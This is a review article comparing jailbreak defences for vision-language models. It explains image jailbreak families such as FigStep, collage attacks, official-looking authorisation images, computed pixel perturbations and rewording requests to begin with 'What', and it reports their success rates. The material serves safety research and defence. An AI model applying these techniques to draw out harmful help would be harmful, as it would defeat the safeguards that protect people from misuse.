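# Jailbreak defences for vision-language models: training-time and inference-time methods compared

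## Vision-language models and the image attacks on them

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text, so a user can ask it about a photograph, a chart or a scanned form. Developers train these models to refuse requests for seriously harmful help, such as planning a fraud or building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give such help anyway. Since 2023, researchers have found many ways to make jailbreaks with images. A model that refuses a typed request will sometimes comply when part of the request is in an image.

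Defences come in two kinds. A training-time defence changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, before anyone uses it. An inference-time defence leaves the weights unchanged and acts while the model answers, either from outside the model or on its internal state. Comparing them requires a basic understanding of how a language model takes in an image and what the attacks exploit in that process.

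### How a picture becomes tokens

Most open VLMs combine parts that were first developed separately. *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists the usual parts: a vision encoder, which extracts features from the image; a projector, which translates those features; and a large language model, which does the reasoning and generates the answer.

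The encoder processes the image first. In the common design, which *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes, it cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through layers of self-attention, which let each position draw on all the others, so each resulting vector carries information about its own patch and the scene around it. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the dimensions for Gemma 3, an open model from Google. An image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 patches, 4,096 in all. Averaging neighbouring patches shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, which leaves 256 visual tokens.

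The language model cannot use these vectors directly. It represents each text token, a word or piece of a word, as an embedding, which is a vector of fixed length. The projector P maps the encoder's vector v for each patch into the same space, producing a vector z = P(v) of the same length as a token embedding. P is usually a single linear layer, a small neural network or an attention-based module, according to *LatentLens* (2026).

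The model then joins the two sequences into one input, z₁, …, zₙ, t₁, …, tₘ, with the visual tokens before the text tokens. The language model treats the visual tokens "exactly as if they were token embeddings" (*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, 2026). Visual tokens sometimes outnumber the rest by a factor of 20 (*AdaptVision*, 2025). The model processes the whole sequence layer by layer, and the vector it holds for a token at a given layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats. This process is called decoding.

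Developers typically join the vision encoder to the language model through visual instruction tuning, which trains the model on images paired with questions and answers. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this as the step that aligns the two modalities. How much of the model is trained varies. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* covers experiments on large recent language models in which only the projector is trained, while the encoder and the language model stay frozen.

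### Why safety training on text leaves a gap

A VLM inherits most of its refusals from its language model, which learned them from text. Harmful content can also enter through images, which this training does not cover, and *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) collects evidence of this pattern from several earlier studies. The projector is not guaranteed to map a picture of a bomb close to the word "bomb" in the way that matters for refusal. *Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) finds that harmful visual tokens land far from the region the language model associates with unsafe words.

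*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap most directly. It tested 472 harmful intents on ten VLMs of 2 to 32 billion parameters, combining eight image conditions (none, blank, noise, a safe photograph, a harmful picture and three styles of printed text) with three kinds of typed query. When the query was harmful, five of the ten models refused more than 90% of the time whatever the picture was. When the query was neutral and only the picture was harmful, refusal ranged from 10% to 93% depending on the model. Printing the harmful request as words in the picture raised refusal on all ten models, to between 62% and 100%. InternVL3.5-8B refused 58% of the time when the picture depicted the harm and 89% when it contained the request as text. The models seem to refuse harmful text more readily than harmful pictures, even when they have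 to read the text off an image.

Li and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the models by searching for individual neurons that drive refusal. They switched off each batch they found and searched again in case other neurons took over their role. For text, they found about 88 neurons per model, under 0.01% of the total, and suppressing them cut refusal of typed requests by 9 to 33 percentage points. For images, they found between zero and nine, and suppressing those had no systematic effect. Any visual safety the models have is spread thinly across many neurons. The pattern also held in four models released as natively multimodal, so adding an image encoder to a finished language model is probably not the whole explanation.

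Two models were exceptions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 91% of harmful typed queries when they came without an image, but only 77% when a harmful picture accompanied them. Qwen3-VL-2B refused more often when given any image, even a blank one.

VLMs are also less safe when a harmful request is printed in an image than when it is typed. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) tested three VLMs that reason before answering, giving them written safety guidance along with 100 harmful requests. LLaVA-CoT gave no harmful answers when the requests were typed, but the attack succeeded 51.5% of the time when they were in the image. The gaps for the other two models were 14 and 19 percentage points. The sample is small, but the result fits the Li data, where eight of the ten models refused printed requests less often than typed ones.

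### Where a defence can act

Five places on this route are open to a defender. They differ in how much control over the model the defender needs.

| Place | What a defence does there | What the defender must control |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Retrains the language model, projector or encoder so that refusal extends to pictures | The training process |
| Input | Screens or alters the image and text, or adds a safety instruction | Only what goes into the model |
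| Hidden states | Shifts the vectors between layers while the model reads or answers | The running model's internals |
| Decoding | Changes the probabilities from which the model picks each next token | The model's token probabilities |
| Output | Judges the finished answer and withholds it if harmful | Only what comes out |

The first row is the training-time approach, and the other four are inference-time approaches. Defences at the input or output often use a guard model, a separate model that judges whether a request or an answer is safe. Defences on hidden states often look for a refusal direction, a direction in which these states change as the model moves between refusing and complying. Any of these defences can be added to many VLMs. The VLM a defender starts from, such as LLaVA-1.5 or Qwen2.5-VL, is called the base model.

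### Three numbers for judging a defence

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack inputs that draw a harmful answer. Somebody or something has to decide which answers count, and the scorer may be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MMJailBench*, use GPT-5 to grade each answer from 1 (a refusal or safe reply) to 5 (detailed operational guidance). They count a grade of 4 or more as a success:

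ASR = (answers graded 4 or 5) ÷ (all attack inputs)

Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Utility is how well the model performs ordinary tasks, which researchers measure with general tests such as MM-Vet or MMBench.

Suppose a VLM faces 200 attack inputs and the scorer counts 60 harmful answers, for an ASR of 30%. A defence reduces the count to 10, which lowers the ASR to 5%. It also raises refusals on 100 harmless requests from 2 to 12, so over-refusal goes from 2% to 12%. Correct answers on a 500-question test of ordinary ability fall from 320 to 310, which lowers utility from 64% to 62%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how the model is used. The three numbers have to be reported together because a program that refused everything would have an ASR of zero, but also 100% over-refusal and zero utility.

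A model can also have a low ASR because it misreads the images. If the undefended model misread the picture in 20 of the 200 attacks, only 180 attacks really tested it, and its 60 harmful answers give a rate of 33%. Wang and colleagues also report this corrected figure, which they call the conditional attack success rate. The definition of over-refusal is debatable too. Li and colleagues include cases where a model declines a benign question paired with a harmful picture, although some users would want at least a few of those refusals. These refusals occurred between 3.5% and 42% of the time, depending on the model.

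### What the attacker can see

An attack also depends on how much access the attacker has to the model. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) uses the standard three levels. A white-box attacker can read the weights and can therefore calculate how any change to the input would change the output. A black-box attacker sees only the model's answers. A gray-box attacker knows some of the model's components, for instance because a company has built its product on a public vision encoder. Of the 65 studies the paper tabulates, 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box and 4 gray-box, while 9 mix levels. In 58 of the studies, the attack uses images or video.

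White-box attacks are the usual threat to a model with public weights, since any attacker can download it. A commercial model behind an interface mainly faces black-box attacks and attacks developed on a public model in the hope that they will also work on the commercial one.

An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in place and designs the input to defeat it. Such an attacker may have full access to the model's weights or none, because knowledge of the defence is separate from knowledge of the model.

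### The attack families

Researchers usually sort image jailbreaks into two groups. In a generation-based attack, the picture shows or spells out part of the harmful request, and an attacker can make one with only black-box access. In an optimisation-based attack, the attacker computes pixel values that push the model towards complying, which normally requires white-box access to some model. Even attacks in the same group can exploit different weaknesses.

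FigStep, which Gong and colleagues introduced in 2023, puts the harmful request into the picture as printed words. It exploits models whose image encoder can read but whose refusals were trained on typed text. Its success now varies widely between models. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, ran it on 313 harmful requests and found an attack success rate (ASR) of 13% on Qwen3-VL-8B, 29% on Gemma-3-4B and 73% on GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, with almost no success on two commercial models. A model that withstands FigStep may still be vulnerable to later variants. One that also disguises the printed text reached 90% on the same Qwen model.

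Some attacks use a picture of the request's subject to give the model a context in which answering seems natural. MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark from 2024, pairs harmful queries with relevant images, and the HADES attack of the same year amplifies the harmful content of the image. According to Chen and colleagues, HADES raised harmful responses by 20 to 40 percentage points, but it also changed the wording of the request, so the increase can't be attributed to the picture alone. In a cleaner test, they kept the instruction identical to the byte and reassigned the generated scenes so that each request came with a scene made for a different one. This lowered the ASR by 12 points on Qwen3-VL-8B but had no significant effect on the other four models in the main panel. Relatedness therefore probably matters, but the effect on Qwen3-VL-8B was not much larger than the roughly 10 points by which two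 scorers can disagree.

**Computed pixel changes.** Pixel values can change by tiny amounts in any combination, while text comes in discrete units. An attacker who can read the model's weights can use this freedom to search for an image that makes a harmful answer more likely. The image may look like an ordinary photograph or like static. Jain and colleagues trace part of the weakness to the image encoders, which are often trained at scale on images alone and share the known fragility of image classifiers. The projector then passes the distorted signal to a language model that has no other access to the image.

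Some attacks split a harmful request between image and text so that neither part looks harmful alone, and the harm appears only when the model combines them. This exploits any safeguard that checks the text and the image separately. *One Modality to Forget Them All* credits Shayegani and colleagues with the first demonstration, which paired a perturbed image with innocuous text. An attacker can also split the request across several images or the frames of a video.

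CS-DJ, an attack from 2025, breaks a request into pieces and scatters them through a collage of unrelated pictures. Its developers argued that the collage's complexity overloads the model's ability to notice harm. Chen and colleagues measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 29% on Qwen3-VL-8B, 60% on Gemma-3-4B and 84% on GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, whereas on most models a plain harmful query rarely succeeded, with or without an unrelated benign picture. Their tests gave less support to the overload explanation. When they varied the number of distinct distracting regions from one to three to nine and held everything else fixed, the ASR on Gemma stayed at about 46%, and a small rise on Qwen was within the range of chance. A seemingly trivial difference in how the software padded the tiles was associated with a 19-point gap on Gemma. It is still unclear whether the number of tiles itself matters.

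That last result also matters for defences, because a filter based on the distraction theory would flag visually busy images. Chen and colleagues tried two simple measures of busyness, pixel entropy and compressed file size, and neither reliably separated attack tiles from harmless photographs.

### Separating the factors: MMJailBench

Most published attacks change the wording, the picture and the way the instruction is delivered all at once, so their success rates alone can't be attributed to any one change. Wang and colleagues built MMJailBench, released in August 2026, to separate these effects. They began with 272 harmful intents in nine domains, such as cyber abuse, economic harm and violence. Each intent appears in six framings (such as an academic analysis or a story), with five kinds of accompanying picture, and as either typed text or text rendered into the image. Combining these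 gives 16,320 inputs per model, and running them all on 16 models produced 261,120 answers. In a check against human experts, the ASR based on GPT-5's grading was within 0.3 points of the ASR based on the experts' grading.

Framing mattered most. The ASR gap between the most and least effective framings of the same intent averaged more than 40 percentage points. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the ASR was below 1% under one framing and above 91% under another. A defence tested under only one framing of each request could therefore look excellent or useless by chance. The spread between individual intents was even wider on 14 of the 16 models, although a range over 272 intents will nearly always exceed a range over six framings. Models generally complied more often with requests involving cyber abuse, economic harm, privacy violations and deception than with those involving physical harm.

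The picture had a smaller effect, and what it showed made the difference:

| Accompanying picture | ASR | Change from no picture (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | – |
| Nature scene | 35.5% | +0.7 |
| Random noise | 35.5% | +0.8 |
| Blank | 37.0% | +2.2 |
| Dangerous context | 43.2% | +8.5 |
| Professional role | 43.6% | +8.8 |
| Task scenario | 44.9% | +10.1 |
| Identity credential | 45.2% | +10.5 |
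| Authorisation document | 47.7% | +13.0 |

A meaningless image barely changed the rate, so relevant image content, rather than the mere presence of visual tokens, weakens refusal in these tests. Wang and colleagues emphasise the official-looking documents, which they think make the request seem legitimate. The averages support this emphasis, but on eight of the 16 models another kind of image drew more harmful answers than the authorisation document did.

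In the row with no picture, over a third of the inputs succeeded through the framing alone. A defence that cancelled everything the pictures add would still leave most of the successful attacks in this benchmark working.

In MMJailBench, typed instructions succeeded 50.7% of the time, compared with 40.6% for instructions rendered as images. Misreading explains little of the gap, since the rates are 50.9% and 42.3% after misread inputs are removed. This result runs against the premise of FigStep, but the two papers make different comparisons. FigStep compares a request printed in an image with a plain typed one, which most models refuse. The typed requests in MMJailBench are already framed to get past refusals, so putting them in an image has less to add. The effect also varies widely between models. Switching between typed and rendered instructions changed the attack success rate by 50.5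 points on LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 and by 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Overall rates ran from about 2% on the most resistant model to 78% on the least.

### Computed images seldom carry over

MMJailBench contains no optimisation-based attacks. The main practical question about these attacks is whether they transfer, meaning that an image computed against a public model also works on a model whose weights the attacker cannot access. Attacks on text-only language models and on image classifiers do transfer, so there was good reason to expect that image attacks on vision-language models would too.

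Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between more than 40 open VLMs and found that they mostly do not. An image computed against one model always jailbroke that model, about as quickly whether or not its language model had been safety-trained. The same image had little or no effect on any other model, even one that shared the attacked model's encoder or language model. Images computed against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but no others.

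Attack images transferred only between near-copies of a model. When two VLMs started from identical weights and one was then trained on some additional data, an image computed against the first partly worked on the second. It raised the share of answers that Claude 3 Opus judged harmful and useful from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model under attack. Further training removed most of the effect. An image that scored 87.5% against a model after one pass through its training data scored about 40% after three passes, where the rate without any attack was around 30%. Attackers with access to several near-copies of the target did much better, in some cases almost as well as if they had access to the target itself.

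Training-time defences change the model's weights, and any such change may stop a previously computed attack image from working, even if the model has learned nothing about safety. A fair test of these defences therefore requires new images computed against the defended model.

Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that the projector was responsible for the failure of attacks to transfer. In one comparison, two VLMs had the same starting parts, but one had its projector trained alone before the language model joined in, and no attacks transferred between them. They also conjectured that the number of possible images matters. The short text strings that transfer between language models come from a space of at most about 10¹⁰⁰ possibilities, while the number of possible images of the size they used has around two million digits, so a search through images may easily find one that exploits a single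 model's peculiarities and works on no other. They noted that their failure to find transferable attacks does not show that none exist. Later work has qualified the result more than overturned it. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) found that such attacks can transfer when two models represent images in closely similar ways, and *FORCE* (2025) reports somewhat better transfer to several older models but rates of only 2% on Llama-3.2 and 11% on Qwen2.5-VL.

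## The case for retraining the model

People who favour training-time defences argue that the weakness lies in the model's weights and that developers should repair it there. A VLM that has learned to refuse harmful requests in pictures needs no second model to monitor it and no extra computation for each query. The refusals also stay with the weights, which matters most for open models, because anyone who downloads one can run it without its developer's filters. Yin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks*, add that filters built from general-purpose language models may misjudge answers because those models were not designed to detect harm. An attacker who has the weights can still retrain the model to comply, so trained refusals make misuse harder but not impossible.

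Most of these methods fit one formula, which Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, write as

minimise over θ: ℓᵤ(θ; Dᵤ) + γ ℓᵣ(θ; Dᵣ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, Dᵤ for a set of harmful requests and Dᵣ for a set of ordinary ones. The loss ℓᵤ is high when the model behaves unsafely on the harmful requests, and ℓᵣ is high when it does badly on the ordinary ones. The coefficient γ sets how much ℓᵣ counts relative to ℓᵤ. The methods differ mainly in how they define ℓᵤ.

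### Teaching refusals by example

The simplest method is to train the model to reproduce written refusals to harmful requests. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach for VLMs in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*. They first examined how visual training affects a language model that already refuses harmful requests. They gave the same text-only questions to LLaVA-1.5-7B and to Vicuna-7B, the language model it is built on. The questions came from XSTest, which contains 200 harmful questions and 250 harmless ones that sound harmful. Vicuna complied with 9.5% of the harmful questions and LLaVA with 26.5%.

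Zong and colleagues concluded that visual training makes the language model forget part of its safety training. However, LLaVA also answered more of the harmless questions than Vicuna did (91.2% against 74%). The answer rates for harmful and harmless questions both rose by about 17 points, so some of the forgetting may be a general drop in the tendency to refuse rather than a reduced ability to recognise harmful questions.

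Harmful training data explains part of the change. Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful text, flagged 247 samples in LLaVA's training set. Removing them and retraining lowered compliance with the harmful XSTest questions to 22.5%, still more than twice Vicuna's rate. If clean visual data also makes the model refuse less often, developers have to add safety examples to the training set.

VLGuard, the dataset that Zong and colleagues built for this purpose, has 2,000 training images, of which 977 are harmful and 1,023 safe. The images come from collections of hateful memes, deceptive advertisements, private photographs and similar material. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time, wrote the instructions and responses, which make about 3,000 examples. Each harmful image has one instruction and a refusal that gives reasons. Each safe image has a harmless instruction with a normal answer and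 a harmful instruction with a refusal. The model can therefore learn to refuse harmful images from the picture alone, but for safe images it also has to use the instruction.

For each example, training minimises the usual language-model loss,

−Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, image, instruction)

which falls as the model gives more probability to each token yᵢ of the written answer. Zong and colleagues tried this in two ways. Post-hoc tuning takes a finished VLM and trains it on VLGuard plus 5,000 ordinary examples from its original training data. Mixed tuning adds VLGuard to the whole training set, where it makes up just 0.3% of the data for LLaVA-1.5. Post-hoc tuning of the 7B model took less than an hour on two GPUs.

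Mixing ordinary examples into the safety data was essential to keep the model from refusing harmless requests. After tuning on VLGuard alone, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered only 41.6% of the harmless XSTest questions and refused requests such as how to kill a Python process. Adding 5,000 LLaVA examples raised the share it answered to 80.8%. Text-only examples from another dataset worked about as well.

In early 2024, retraining looked close to a complete fix. After LLaVA-1.5-7B was retrained on VLGuard, the success rate of the FigStep attack fell from 90.4% to 0. On VLGuard's test set, compliance with harmful instructions about safe images fell from 87.5% to 0.9%, while average scores on two visual question-answering tests held steady. The main scorer counted an attack as successful whenever the answer lacked a stock refusal phrase, but scoring with Llama Guard gave nearly the same figures for FigStep,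 88.8% before and 0 after. A typed attack that dictates the first words of the answer still succeeded 13% of the time, down from 78%.

Zong and colleagues left the problem of defending against white-box attacks to future work. When they computed attack images against the tuned models, the models produced more toxic text than with a benign image, but less than the original model did under attack.

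### Comparing two answers

Preference training shows the model two answers to the same request, with one marked as better, whereas training on written refusals gives it a single answer to imitate. *SPA-VL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides 100,788 such comparisons, each with an image, a question, a chosen answer and a rejected one. The answers came from 12 VLMs. GPT-4V picked the better answer in each pair for harmlessness and helpfulness, and it judged each pair twice with the order swapped so that position would not bias the choice. The labels are only relative, so a chosen answer can still be unsafe. A safety classifier judged 12% of the chosen answers in the training set unsafe, compared with 42% of the rejected ones.

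Zhang and colleagues used the data in two standard ways. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model learns to write answers that score well with a separate reward model, itself trained on preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no reward model and minimises

L = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

where x is the image and question, y⁺ the chosen answer, y⁻ the rejected one, π the model in training, π₀ a frozen copy of it from before training, and σ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start both ratios equal 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Suppose training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626. The model lowers its loss by widening the gap between the answers, and the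 comparison with π₀ discourages it from drifting too far in doing so.

DPO lowered the attack success rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B on MM-SafetyBench from 20.5% to 0.6%, and PPO lowered it to 0.45%. On a test set of 265 harmful questions about images, each method cut the model's share of unsafe answers from 44% to zero. DPO also cut the share from 26% to 0.8% for InternLMXComposer-7B and from 7.6% to 3.0% for QwenVL-Chat-7B. These drops were smaller because the two models started from lower rates. Helpfulness ratings rose with the amount of training data, probably because the comparisons rewarded helpful answers as well as harmless ones.

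The method needs a fair amount of data. With 1,000 comparisons, DPO left the MM-SafetyBench rate at 18.8%, about the same as with no training. The rate fell to 4.5% with 5,000 comparisons and 0.6% with 30,000, but 90,000 brought no further gain. The variety of answers also mattered. Zhang and colleagues trained on roughly 10,000 comparisons at a time and changed which models supplied the answers. Typed requests with a dictated opening succeeded 65% of the time when all the answers came from the three safest models, 61% when they came from the five least safe, and 6.5% when they came from all 12. A model apparently learns little about the difference between good and bad answers if it sees only one kind.

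They also compared training the language model alone with training it together with the projector. Training the projector too made almost no difference on typed requests, but it lowered the ASR from 5.4% to 1.2% on the MM-SafetyBench images that combine a generated scene with printed text. This is consistent with the idea that part of the weakness arises in the projector, but the evidence is weak because the drop was only from nine harmful answers to two, out of 168.

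The size of these improvements also depends heavily on the starting point. Zhang and colleagues found that undefended LLaVA-1.5-7B complied with 98% of the plain typed requests in AdvBench, a standard list of harmful instructions, while Zong and colleagues had measured 6.5% for the same model on the same list. The two teams probably prompted the model differently. With baselines this far apart, a drop of 98 points in one paper and 6 in another may reflect defences that are about equally effective.

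### Whether text alone is enough

Collecting harmful images and writing questions about them is slow, and developers would have to repeat the work for audio and video. In *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) propose avoiding this work by retraining only the language model, using only text, because every input to a VLM ends up there.

Their method is a form of unlearning, which means training a model to lose a behaviour or a piece of knowledge. It combines three losses. The first, ℓ_harm, is the ordinary language-model loss on harmful answers to harmful requests, and the training pushes it up instead of down, so that those answers become less likely. The second, ℓ_refuse, is the same loss on a safe reply such as a refusal, and the training pushes it down. The third, ℓ_keep, measures how far the model's output on ordinary questions has moved from that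 of the original model. At each step the weights change by

θ ← θ − ( −0.5 ∇ℓ_harm + ∇ℓ_refuse + ∇ℓ_keep )

with ∇ marking the direction in which each loss rises fastest.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the retrained model on image attacks it had not been trained on. They used Jailbreak in Pieces, the split image-and-text attack by Shayegani and colleagues, and a small version of JailbreakV, a mixed collection of attacks. The figures below are for LLaVA-1.5-7B, scored by Llama Guard.

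| Training | Jailbreak in Pieces, ASR | Small JailbreakV, ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 37.5% |
| Unlearning, text only | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| Unlearning, FigStep images | 28.5% | 21.0% |
| Refusal examples, FigStep images | 61.1% | 38.2% |
| Refusal examples, JailbreakV images | 7.9% | 6.8% |

Accuracy on questions about ordinary images stayed at 68%, and the text-only training took about a sixth of the time. Answers to ordinary text questions got somewhat worse, with their score from a reward model that predicts human preference falling from 0.49 to 0.31.

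Chakraborty and colleagues conclude from these results that covering different harms matters more than including images in the data, and that adding images to the unlearning brings no benefit. The first conclusion is better supported. The table doesn't quite support the second, because their image-based unlearning used only the small FigStep set, while their text data covered a wide range of harms. Once the training images were varied, training on plain refusal examples did almost as well as text-only unlearning on Jailbreak in Pieces.

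Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA on an existing set of text-only refusals. This stopped typed attacks, but FigStep's success rate only fell from 90.4% to 87%. Chakraborty and colleagues found that unlearning does generalise, and their explanation could reconcile the two findings. Refusal examples teach the model to give a fixed reply to requests that look a certain way, so a request in an unfamiliar form may get through, and once the model has begun to answer, it continues. Unlearning makes the harmful continuation less likely, whatever came before it. In one of their examples, the unlearned model starts to comply and then breaks off.

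This is plausible, but it has not been tested in a way that would settle it. The two teams used different text data and different attacks, and Chakraborty and colleagues did not train a model on text-only refusals for comparison. The neuron study by Li and colleagues also gives some reason for caution, because the neurons that drove refusal of typed requests had few counterparts for harmful pictures. Retraining that depends on the model recognising a harmful request might therefore not carry over from text to pictures. Unlearning is more likely to carry over because it works on the model's answer.

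### Training against a built-in attacker

Unlike the methods discussed so far, adversarial training prepares a model for an attacker who can read its weights. It alternates between finding the input that most reliably breaks the current model and updating the model to withstand that input. The most developed version for VLM jailbreaks is Yin and colleagues' SafeMLLM.

Running a full image attack at every step would be very slow, because each change to a pixel has to pass through the image encoder. SafeMLLM skips the encoder by replacing the attack image and attack suffix with two small blocks of freely adjustable vectors. The first block, Pʰ, goes before the typed request x, where the visual tokens would normally be. The second, Pᵗ, goes after it, where attackers often add a string of text. According to Papernotes' *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks*,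 a summary of the CVPR 2026 version, 8 such vectors replace the 576 visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5-13B, which shortens an attack step from 264 seconds to 39.

In the inner step the weights stay fixed and the blocks change. For each harmful request, GPT-4 Turbo has written an opening that agrees to help, c, and a refusal, r. The blocks move to minimise

L_attack = −Σ log p(c | Pʰ, x, Pᵗ) − λ Σ log σ( log p(c | Pʰ, x, Pᵗ) − log p(r | Pʰ, x, Pᵗ) )

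The first term makes agreement more likely, and the second makes it more likely than refusal. Yin and colleagues use this comparison because simply lowering the probability of a refusal could make the model produce nonsense.

The outer step keeps the blocks fixed and updates the weights. The loss has the same form with c and r exchanged, so the model learns to refuse even with the worst blocks the inner step could find. It also includes the ordinary loss on harmless questions about images, to preserve utility. Training updates the projector and the language model but keeps the image encoder frozen. The cycle then repeats with new requests and new blocks.

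Yin and colleagues tested six VLMs against six attacks. ImgJP and VAA compute images, GCG computes a meaningless text suffix, and AutoDAN searches for natural-sounding text to add to the request. FigStep and MM-SafetyBench need only black-box access. VLGuard was available for the two LLaVA models, so their averages allow a comparison.

| Attack | Access | No defence | VLGuard | SafeMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
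| ImgJP | White-box, image | 67.0% | 62.0% | 3.0% |
| VAA | White-box, image | 48.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| GCG | White-box, text | 63.0% | 52.5% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | White-box, text | 82.5% | 71.0% | 0.5% |
| FigStep | Black-box | 43.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Black-box | 25.3% | 0% | 0% |

VLGuard was sufficient on its own against the black-box attacks. It did little against three of the four white-box attacks, and on the 7B model ImgJP succeeded more often after VLGuard tuning (88%) than before (75%). Attack success rates against SafeMLLM were close to zero throughout. Papernotes reports somewhat higher averages for the conference version of SafeMLLM, 5.2% for ImgJP and 2.3% for MM-SafetyBench across all six models, but the conclusion is the same.

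The attackers in these tests had the weights of the defended models, so old attack images failing on changed weights cannot fully explain the low attack success rates. However, they used the attacks' standard settings, and nobody redesigned an attack around SafeMLLM's training method. The samples were also small, with 100 requests for most of the white-box attacks and 40 for VAA.

Yin and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the comparison between agreement and refusal, the attack success rate of ImgJP on MiniGPT-v4-13B rose from 0 to 23%. Removing any single part made little difference on LLaVA-13B, which they attributed to its language model's existing safety training. Two of the three models needed the term for ordinary questions. The full method kept ratings of answers to these questions near those of the untuned models, but removing the term lowered InstructBLIP-13B's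 rating from GPT-4 Turbo from 7.3 to 2.0 out of 10, because the model refused so often.

A second method, ProEAT, also trains against attacks on images and text together. *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) reports tests with five attacks on three models. ProEAT beat earlier defences by 34 points on average and reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs by about 1%.

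**Robust encoders.** *AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) trains the image encoder instead of the language model, applying the DPO formula to images. The model describes a clean image, then describes the same image after a computed change has pushed the encoder's output as far as possible from the original. The first description serves as the chosen answer and the second as the rejected one. A further loss term rewards the model for describing the altered image correctly. To save computation, Liu and colleagues train the encoder inside a small VLM and then move it into a larger one such as LLaVA-1.5-7B.

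AdPO aims for general robustness, meaning that the model should still recognise what is in a picture when attacked. On VQAv2, a test of questions about photographs, accuracy under attack rose from 0 to 37.6%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 74.5% to 73.6%. Liu and colleagues also ran attacks that try to make the model output a chosen sentence, such as a false caption or medical statement. These succeeded on all 100 attempts with the original encoder and on none with AdPO's.

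None of those sentences answers a harmful request, so the tests do not show how AdPO would fare against jailbreaks. It might well help against computed images, which depend on distorting what the encoder passes on. However, the attacks in these tests changed each pixel by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels, while the white-box jailbreak images that Zong and colleagues used allowed changes of up to 16. There is no reason to expect AdPO to help against FigStep, because the encoder already reads the printed request correctly and a more robust encoder would read it just as well.

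### Does the model learn what harm is?

The main objection to supervised safety tuning is that the model may learn to spot superficial features of the training requests instead of recognising harm. Chen, Yao and colleagues tested this by counting the first words of the instructions in VLGuard. More than 80% of the harmless instructions begin with "what", and only harmful ones begin with "share", so a model could lower its training loss considerably by attending to the first word.

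The tuned models do seem to have learned this. Chen, Yao and colleagues reworded harmful requests to begin with "What" and harmless ones to begin with "Share". They tried three rewordings of each harmful request and counted a success if any of the three led to a harmful answer.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | ASR, original wording | ASR, reworded | Over-refusal, original wording | Over-refusal, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
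| No defence | 64.3% | 90.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| VLGuard, mixed tuning | 0.2% | 55.0% | 4.5% | 91.8% |
| VLGuard, post-hoc tuning | 0.2% | 46.8% | 2.7% | 90.8% |
| Unlearning (NPO) | 2.5% | 12.9% | 2.5% | 11.7% |
| Unlearning (RMU) | 1.3% | 10.2% | 1.3% | 7.6% |

Three tries make any attack look stronger, and the undefended model's rate rose too. With a single rewording, the attack on the tuned model worked about a quarter of the time. Paraphrases that did not begin with "What" remained ineffective, however, so the attack's success depended on the first word. Hiding "What" from the model made a refusal much more likely, and hiding "Share" in harmless requests made one less likely. The over-refusal figures are perhaps more revealing, since a model that had learned to recognise harm should not refuse nine in ten harmless requests because of how they start.

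A defender of tuning can answer that this is a flaw in one dataset, VLGuard, whose instructions GPT-4V wrote, and that more varied wording would remove the cue. Varied wording helps, but it removes only the cues that somebody has thought to look for. While building SPA-VL, Zhang and colleagues noticed a similar pattern: the first round of questions typically began with "what" or "how". They had a model rewrite these as harder questions and as statements. Training on all three forms lowered the ASR of typed requests with a dictated opening to 6.5%, compared with 24% after training on the easy questions alone. Even so, Chen, Yao and colleagues found that "what" still dominates SPA-VL's questions.

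Zong and colleagues found some evidence that VLGuard teaches a model more than to recognise wording. They left all privacy-related examples out of a training run, and the tuned model still refused every harmful image in that category. This evidence is weaker because the same model wrote both the training and test instructions with the same prompt, so any habits of phrasing would appear in the unseen category too.

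Adversarial training should work better in principle, because its inner step searches for whatever breaks the model, so nobody has to guess the cue. Whether SafeMLLM avoids the problem is an open question, because none of the six attacks that Yin and colleagues used exploits wording habits in the training data.

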